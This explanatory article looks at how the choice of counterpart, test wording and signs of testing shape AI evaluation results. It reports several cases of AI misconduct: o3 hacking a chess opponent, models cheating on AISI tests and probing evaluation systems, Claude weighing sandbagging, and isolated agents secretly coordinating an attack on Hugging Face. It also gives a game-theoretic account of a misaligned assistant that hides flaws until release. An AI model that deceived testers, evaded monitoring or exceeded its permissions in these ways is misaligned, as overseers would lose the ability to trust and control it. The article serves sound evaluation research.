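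Self-play can even make a language model appear to respond to its opponent. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each player's next choice from five facts, including the opponent's last choice, the risk level and the gap between the players. The opponent's last choice carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 43% for Claude Opus 5. The 43% doesn't establish that Opus 5 reacts to its rival, because Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every low-risk decision and in almost no high-risk one. Its copy did the same, so the opponent's last choice merely indicated the risk level. Testing Opus 5 against a rival that sometimes took risks at random would show whether it reacts to its opponent at all.

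Players with similar averages can also respond differently to their opponents. GPT-5.4-nano's 54% is close to the human rate, but the opponent's last choice carried only 7% of the weight in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's choices. That figure is uncertain because the statistical model predicted those choices poorly. Even so, testers have little reason to expect GPT-5.4-nano and a person to react alike to a new opponent.

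### The same game in different words

A tester can attribute a change in behaviour to the counterpart only if the wording of the test stays the same, because language models can respond strongly to changes that don't alter the game.

Zheng and colleagues gave models two descriptions of the same prisoner's dilemma. The first said that the game would last one round, and the second said that it would continue after each round with a probability of zero. The models cooperated 16% of the time on average with the first wording and 33% with the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 38% of the time with one wording and 100% with the other. People cooperated about 10% and 9% of the time.

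Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran repeated games in English and Vietnamese with three models. They report that the language used sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model did.

Wording may matter partly because a model that cannot keep track of the game may choose Safe or Unsafe for reasons unrelated to risk or to its rival. In the race experiments, Pham and colleagues quizzed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, its Unsafe rate in races rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

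Instructions about character had a much larger effect. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a tester introduces the scripted counterpart and the adaptive one even slightly differently, the introductions may account for the whole difference in results.

### Unfamiliar partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on cooperation that tested language-model agents with partners their developers had never seen. Twenty-five teams completed the contest in 2024. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the programs around it, which could store memories, do calculations or prepare the model's input.

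The agents talked and made decisions in five settings. In one, merchants haggled over fruit. In another, workers decided whether to join a strike, which would raise wages only if enough of them took part. As in Melting Pot, the tested agent was sometimes in the majority and sometimes a visitor among unfamiliar agents. The organisers based the other players on common human types, such as people who always help, who refuse to change their minds, or who cooperate only if others do.

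During a two-month practice phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and receive a score. The final phase used new versions of the settings and new players, including some of the best entries from other teams. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice phase. The average final score was 0.43 out of a theoretical maximum of 1, and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' simple "rational" agent.

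Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have overfitted their agents to the practice scenarios. This can happen even if nobody retrains the model, because developers keep the agent that does best against the practice partners. So even if a language model was never trained against a particular opponent, the finished agent may not do equally well with others.

The contest cannot show how much of the drop came from the partners, because the settings changed too and the model sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. To isolate the partners' effect, the organisers would have to run the final agents in the practice settings with new players, and in the new settings with the practice players.

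### Several agents in one safety test

*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) measures harmful behaviour directly, whereas the contest measured cooperation, and it compares agents that work alone with agents that interact. One language model writes a difficult scenario for one or more agents, for example a finance agent and a health agent with different tools. Another model decides whose turn it is and what each agent currently believes or feels. A group of judge models then rates each agent from −2 (seriously harmful) to +2, and the lowest rating counts.

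The researchers tested four models in 100 scenarios for each set of conditions. Under every set of conditions, unsafe behaviour appeared more often in scenarios with several agents than in scenarios with one. The researchers suggest that agents may behave less safely when they interact.

The measure favours that result because it counts a scenario as unsafe if at least one agent in it behaves unsafely. If each agent misbehaves in 20% of scenarios, whatever the others do, then 20% of scenarios with one agent are unsafe, compared with 49% of scenarios with three. Three is realistic, since the 50 scenarios that one researcher rated by hand contained 156 agents. Interaction may well make the agents less safe, but the researchers would have to compare the rates per agent to show this.

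The rate per scenario is still the right measure for an operator who wants to know how often anything goes wrong in a group, but it does not show that the presence of other agents changes how each one behaves. The agents in a scenario also all ran on the same tested model with different instructions, so the experiment is closer to a test with copies than with unrelated agents.

Changing the model that writes the scenarios had a large effect. The table gives the share of agents that behaved unsafely when the writer could see earlier scenarios and their scores:

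| Tested model | Amazon's Nova Lite writes | DeepSeek-R1 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Nova Pro | 17.4% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 60.4% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 17.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest model with both writers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from last place to second, although the researchers say the safety ranking stayed the same. A developer could rely on this test to identify the safest of the four models but not to rank the other three.

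Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *OpenART Arena* that static tests can miss safety failures.

### An opponent too strong to beat

A counterpart's strength may also affect safety. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, cite a case in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked its opponent in chess to avoid losing. A model has less to gain from tampering when it can win by ordinary moves, so it might tamper more often against a stronger engine. If so, a test against a weak engine would miss the problem.

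The chess case only suggests such an effect. To establish it, a tester would have to run the same model against engines of several strengths, with the same instructions and access to the computer, and count its attempts to tamper. Some models might tamper even when they are winning, for example because they treat any route to a win as acceptable.

Chess engines have a setting for playing strength, so it is easy to vary how strong the opponent is. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) used the engine Stockfish at ratings of 1320 and 2200, with 20 games per condition. The researchers scored the final position of each game on a scale where positive numbers favour the language model and −1000 is the lowest score. A reasoning version of Grok had a median of +30 against the weaker setting and −468.5 against the stronger one. Five other language models had medians at or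 near −1000 even against the weaker setting, about the same as a player choosing moves at random. These results measure only how well the models played, but they show that a tester has to choose the strengths separately for each model, since one model can match an engine that another has no chance against.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model a hacking task that was impossible to solve, so the model, like a player facing an unbeatable engine, had no legitimate way to succeed. AISI reports that the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

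Difficulty probably does not fully explain why models cheat. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated. If models cheated mainly because they were stuck, weaker models should have cheated more often, but the rate did not follow capability. AISI attributes the differences more to how developers trained and aligned the models than to capability. The tests did not vary difficulty for a single model, so they do not show whether a model cheats more when it cannot win.

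### When the counterpart gives the test away

If a model behaves well with a scripted user and badly with one who adapts, the adaptive user may have led it into situations that the script never reached. The model may also have recognised the script as a test, perhaps because the user repeated stock phrases or ignored its questions. In the first case, the tester needs more varied opponents, but in the second, even a large collection of crude scripts would give the same misleading result.

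A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. If it were equally suspicious in real conversations, it could not use its suspicion to tell them from tests, so testers also need to know how often it suspects a test in ordinary use.

Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a risk report in which Anthropic found that, in some scenarios, its models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The company also warns that a model could deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Such behaviour may become harder to notice. Developers often use one AI system to check another's actions and written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

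In a transcript that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 was given documents stating that a high score in biology would prevent its release. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, but then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones. A tester who saw only the answers would have recorded good behaviour without learning what the model would have done if it had not suspected an ethics test.

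### Testing as a game between tester and model

Kovařík and colleagues argue that testers should use game theory to analyse such situations, treating the model as a player that may choose its behaviour strategically. This does not require the model to have conscious intentions. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from replicating fast by checking their replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those.

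The main example is a coding assistant that a company puts through 1,000 tests and, if none reveals a flaw, releases for 10,000 uses. The assistant may be aligned, in which case it always writes secure code, or misaligned, in which case it gains from inserting security flaws after release. The company initially considers the two equally likely.

The simplest argument for safety assumes that a misaligned assistant inserts flaws at a fixed rate, such as 1% of the time, so it would almost certainly fail at least one of the 1,000 tests. But a strategic assistant that recognises every test would pass them all and misbehave only in use.

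If the assistant cannot tell tests from uses, it has to pick a single probability p of inserting a flaw. Suppose it gains one point per flaw after release and nothing otherwise. It does best by maximising

(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000

The first factor is the chance that the assistant passes every test, and the rest is the expected number of flaws it inserts afterwards. Its best choice is p = 1/1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and leads it to insert about 10 flaws if released.

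If the company doubled the number of tests, the assistant's best choice of p would fall to 1/2,001, and its chance of passing would stay at about 37%. The extra tests would still help, because the assistant would insert only about 5 flaws after release instead of 10.

In a further version, the assistant sometimes sees a clear sign that it is in real use. It can then behave perfectly in every test and wait for the sign. The table compares the four versions, assuming in the last one that the sign appears in 1% of uses and never in a test:

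| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Flaws in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from uses | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Sees a clear sign in 1% of uses | 100% | 50% | 100 |

In the last two rows, passing the tests provides no evidence, since the chance of misalignment stays at the original 50%. By the same formula, waiting is the assistant's best strategy if at least one use in 1,001 contains a clear sign. With more tests, waiting is worthwhile even if signs are rarer, because misbehaving without a sign becomes riskier.

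The counterpart can be a sign of whether a model is being tested or used. If every test uses a scripted user, the model encounters users who change tactics in response to it only in real use. It could then misbehave only with counterparts that adapt. To remove this difference between testing and use, the tester would have to include counterparts that adapt, because making the scripts sound more natural would not be enough.

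All of this assumes the company notices every flaw in a test. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could cause only harm that looks like an honest mistake or goes undetected. They also warn against applying their figures to real systems, since the examples leave out the cost of testing and much else.

Critics could reply that companies will always be able to make tests look real, or will detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues answer that nobody knows how well future methods will work on future models, and that a model might also learn to interfere with such examinations. Others may object that any test of a sufficiently capable system creates a false sense of safety, but Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for that far from conclusive.

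### Separating an opponent effect from test recognition

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing the counterpart and the signs of a test independently. This requires four conditions, with the same task and wording apart from those signs. The figures here are invented to show how to read the results:

| Counterpart | Failures with obvious signs of a test | Failures without obvious signs |
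|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 2% | 6% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 9% |

In this example, the adaptive counterpart raises the failure rate by 3 percentage points whether or not there are signs of a test. Removing the signs raises it by 4 points with either counterpart. A tester who compared only a crude script with a realistic adaptive user would see a rise from 2% to 9% and might attribute all 7 points to the change of counterpart. If the scripted and adaptive rows were equal in both columns, there would be no evidence that the counterpart mattered, and recognition of the test would explain the whole rise.

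Small differences take many conversations to detect. An experimenter needs about 600 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 5%.

It is hard to make a scripted counterpart look as real as an adaptive one. Experimenters can record an adaptive counterpart's messages and replay them to a fresh copy of the model. This keeps the style identical, but the replayed messages don't respond to what the new copy writes, and in an open conversation it may notice that the replies don't fit. Games with a short list of moves avoid much of this problem, since "rock" looks the same whether a script or a learner plays it. Experimenters can also describe both counterparts in the same way. Zheng and colleagues told the models that their opponent was a computer algorithm, so the two bots differed only in their moves. The difference in results between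 the bots is therefore unlikely to come from the models recognizing a test.

Experimenters can also prevent the counterpart's later replies from affecting the result. Pham and colleagues did this in a study of wording by saving positions from earlier races and asking the model for a single new move in each. The largest difference between two wordings was 17 percentage points at the saved positions and 34 points over complete races, although they caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. The same method could test whether a model chooses differently when only the description of its opponent changes.

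Asking a model whether it recognised a test is a weaker method than assigning the signs of a test at random, which lets an experimenter measure their effect on behaviour without relying on the model's own account. In AISI's study of cheating, models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, and some wrote almost no reasoning before they cheated. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

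## Records of deployed systems

A deployed system faces real rivals, players and users, so testers don't have to wonder whether artificial ones behave realistically. But nobody assigns these opponents at random, and the system often changes at the same time as they do. Records of use are therefore most informative when researchers can compare them with an earlier test of the same system, or with a group that used it among different opponents.

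### Petrol stations whose rivals also use pricing software

In simulated markets, high prices often depended on which program a seller faced. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) tests for a similar effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from prices. They searched each station's history for structural breaks, meaning sudden changes in how it set prices, and looked for stations where several measures of pricing changed at about the same time. In roughly 30% of stations, several measures changed within four weeks of each other, mostly in mid-2017. The researchers then examined margins, the difference between a station's retail price and the wholesale price. The 28% in the table is an estimate that Assad and colleagues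 gave in a 2020 version of the study:

| Local market | Margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, no local rival | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% higher |
| Three stations | Higher only if all three adopt |

The 28% increase was in the margin, so the pump price rose by a much smaller percentage. A station that had been earning 8 cents a litre above the wholesale price would now earn about 10.

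A trial of the software at a single station would have missed this effect. If the station's only rival still set prices the old way, margins would have stayed the same, and a regulator might have concluded that the software was harmless to drivers.

The main difficulty is that stations choose whether to adopt the software, and some may have done so because they expected margins to rise anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a chain's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A chain is unlikely to choose software for the whole country because of conditions around one station. But this method works only if the headquarters' decision affects margins through the software alone. If chains changed their pricing strategy in other ways at the same time, the estimate also includes the effect of those changes.

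Stations without local rivals are a partial control group. If the software had simply predicted demand better, or if margins had been rising across the country, these stations should have earned more too. Errors in identifying adopters are probably a smaller concern, because random errors would tend to make the groups look more alike.

The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the software's effect depends on whether rivals use it, but weaker evidence about why. The programs may have learned to avoid undercutting each other, but Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also raise the possibility of collusion among firms that use the same software. These explanations are hard to distinguish using prices alone.

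### Game programs that the public could play

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI built programs for Dota 2, an online battle game usually played by two teams of five, and tested them against many kinds of opponents. The first program, which played one against one, beat scripted bots in March 2017 but "got confused against humans" (OpenAI, 2018). It began to beat people after the developers randomly varied the characters' health, speed and other properties during training.

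OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) contains an unusually direct comparison, in which the same version of a program played two top professionals. On 9 August it beat Arteezy by ten games to none. The next day Sumail lost six games to a newer version, then played the 9 August version and won two games out of three. Sumail had just practised against the newer version, and three games are too few to measure how differently the older one performed against the two players.

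OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament try to beat the program by any means, and they played over 1,000 games. Three types of strategy worked. In one, players lured a crowd of computer-controlled troops into chasing them around the map until the program's tower fell.

The five-player program, OpenAI Five, first beat OpenAI's scripted baseline in April 2018. A version from three weeks later won one game and lost one against a team of employees who ranked slightly below the average player. In August, the program won two of three games against a team in the top 0.05% of players (OpenAI, 2018), losing the third after the audience deliberately picked unhelpful characters for it. It lost to professionals 17 days later. One of the game's rules had also changed by then, although OpenAI did not think this explained the losses.

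In April 2019, after months of further training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that one such match does not prove that a program can handle everything people might try. At the 95% confidence level, two wins in two games are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 78%.

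Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days to find out whether people could exploit it. The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, mostly because players often quit when they were losing. The program won 99.0% of the games that people finished.

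The losses were concentrated in a few teams. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, one team won ten games, nearly a quarter of all the program's losses. Teams with at least one win won 24% of their games overall. That figure overstates their chances of winning, because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every game. Even so, the 0.6% failure rate applies to that weekend's mix of players and would greatly underestimate how often the program fails against opponents like the team with ten wins.

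The public games therefore showed, as the championship match had, that the program was strong in general, but they also revealed opponents who could beat it repeatedly. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that works against handwritten bots. Four days may have been too short to find a difficult one, since KataGo had been public for years before anyone exploited its weakness with rings.

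OpenAI Five also played alongside people, although it had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. OpenAI (2019) had assumed that this would need special training and was surprised by how well it worked. The company's evidence was mainly comments from human teammates, so it does not show how much worse the program played with them than with copies of itself.

AlphaStar, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played the strategy game StarCraft II. In December 2018 it beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 in private, according to DeepMind (2019). A later version lost to him in public, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Both the program and MaNa's experience had changed by then, so we can't tell from the loss which change mattered more.

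Later in 2019, AlphaStar played ranked games on the public server, and DeepMind reported that it placed above 99.8% of active players. This result is hard to compare with the earlier matches because, according to Vice, the January version could play only one of the game's three factions, and only against that same faction, while the ranked version could play all three.

DeepMind also tried to keep AlphaStar's identity secret during the ranked games. Scientific American reports that some players noticed the accounts after 50 games, and that DeepMind then took steps to keep the trial blind. People who don't know they are playing a program can't prepare for its weaknesses. AlphaStar's rank is therefore good evidence of how it did against ordinary players, but OpenAI's public games are better evidence of how a program performs when people try to exploit it.

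### Tests built from real conversations

Game developers can open a program to the public and count its losses, but a company may want to know how often a language model will misbehave before anyone uses it. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other language models count the known kinds. After the new model is released, the researchers apply the same counting method to its real conversations with users.

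This makes the comparison between test and use much more direct than in the games. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
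|---|---|---|---|
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a simulation correctly predicted that a model would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor. But it also predicted a sharp fall in calculator hacking, which instead tripled. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

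A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation's forecast was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall by the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It did better where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and was closer in 8 of those 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody can identify them with certainty before release.

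Williams and colleagues improved the simulation and revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table after the release, but before they looked at the results from real use. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. The forecasts were blind to the outcome, which matters most for a fair test, but a company deciding on the release would not have had these exact numbers.

The simulation stops after one new reply, and the recorded users were replying to the old model. It therefore cannot show whether a real user would object to a worrying answer, ask for more or try the same trick again.

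Williams and colleagues estimated how much of the error came from the change in conversations. After the release, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself, which include people's reactions to the new model's earlier answers. They then compared the results with those from the older conversations. If the simulation had otherwise matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The largest errors in these releases therefore came mostly from technical differences between the simulation and the service, and less from changes in what users wrote.

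Preliminary attempts to simulate several exchanges also didn't help meaningfully. But both models belonged to the same series and were used in the same chat product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold for a model with substantially new abilities, which people might use in new ways. Old conversations also contain no attempts to exploit a weakness that only the new model has.

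The method reduces the problem of models recognising tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the traditional tests. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI has also tried the method on coding agents, with another language model simulating the tools and files they use. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, even a convincing simulation of tools does not reproduce what happens when many agents run at once and can influence each other.

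### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

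Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked spoiling their own results but would give the others useful information.

The incident happened during a test, not in a deployed product, but it shows that testers can be wrong about which counterparts an agent will meet. The testers had planned to measure agents working alone, yet some of the agents had hundreds of collaborators. Results from such a test cannot be assumed to show how an isolated agent behaves, and a properly isolated test would not have shown what the group could do.

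The share of agents that attacked is not a reliable failure rate either. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them, but many joined after reading what others had written. Because their decisions were linked, the 700 agents are closer to one observation than to 700 for predicting the next test. There might have been no attack if the agents had never found a way to communicate, or thousands of attackers if more of them had found it.

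It is also unclear how much the group changed each agent's behaviour. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. An experimenter could measure the group's effect by giving similar agents the same impossible tasks in a properly contained environment, with and without a way to communicate.

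The record is incomplete. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. The tested agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, although only on a small scale. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

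### Other incidents and a live trial

Anderson's review discusses the July incident alongside two others. In a test by AISI, copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated with agents from other test runs through public websites. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used the company's model Claude to divide a spying campaign into tasks that each looked harmless, then given them to other copies of Claude. A safety test might show that Claude refuses the whole plan when asked directly, but no single copy was asked to carry out the whole plan.

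Anderson concludes that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each member behaves safely on its own, and that developers rarely test for this. Published safety reports contain very few evaluations of groups. The incidents show that groups can be unsafe in this way, but not how common the problem is, because Anderson chose prominent cases and incident reports don't cover groups that work as intended. Anderson also cites some evidence in the other direction, from an experiment in which a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text.

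The review also reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated market with other agents. Anthropic attributed this to the two kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.8, after the company removed them. Comparing the models gives stronger evidence than a single incident report, but it cannot show which kind of training was responsible, and other things may have changed between the models.

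In a February 2026 trial, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave language-model agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control over their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them misbehave. The resulting paper, *Agents of Chaos*, describes eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to other agents.

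In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret, then to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails and first suggested partial solutions. When the researcher kept pressing, the agent proposed resetting its email account. After the researcher confirmed this twice, it carried out the reset and lost access to its own mail. A script that made the request once would probably have recorded only the first, harmless replies.

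Shapira and colleagues did not run such a script for comparison, and they were not trying to estimate how often agents fail. They also ignored the software's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. An operator who followed that advice would expose the agent to fewer hostile users and should see fewer of these failures. The trial is strong evidence that such failures can happen when people adapt to an agent's replies, but it does not show how often they would happen in a more careful deployment.
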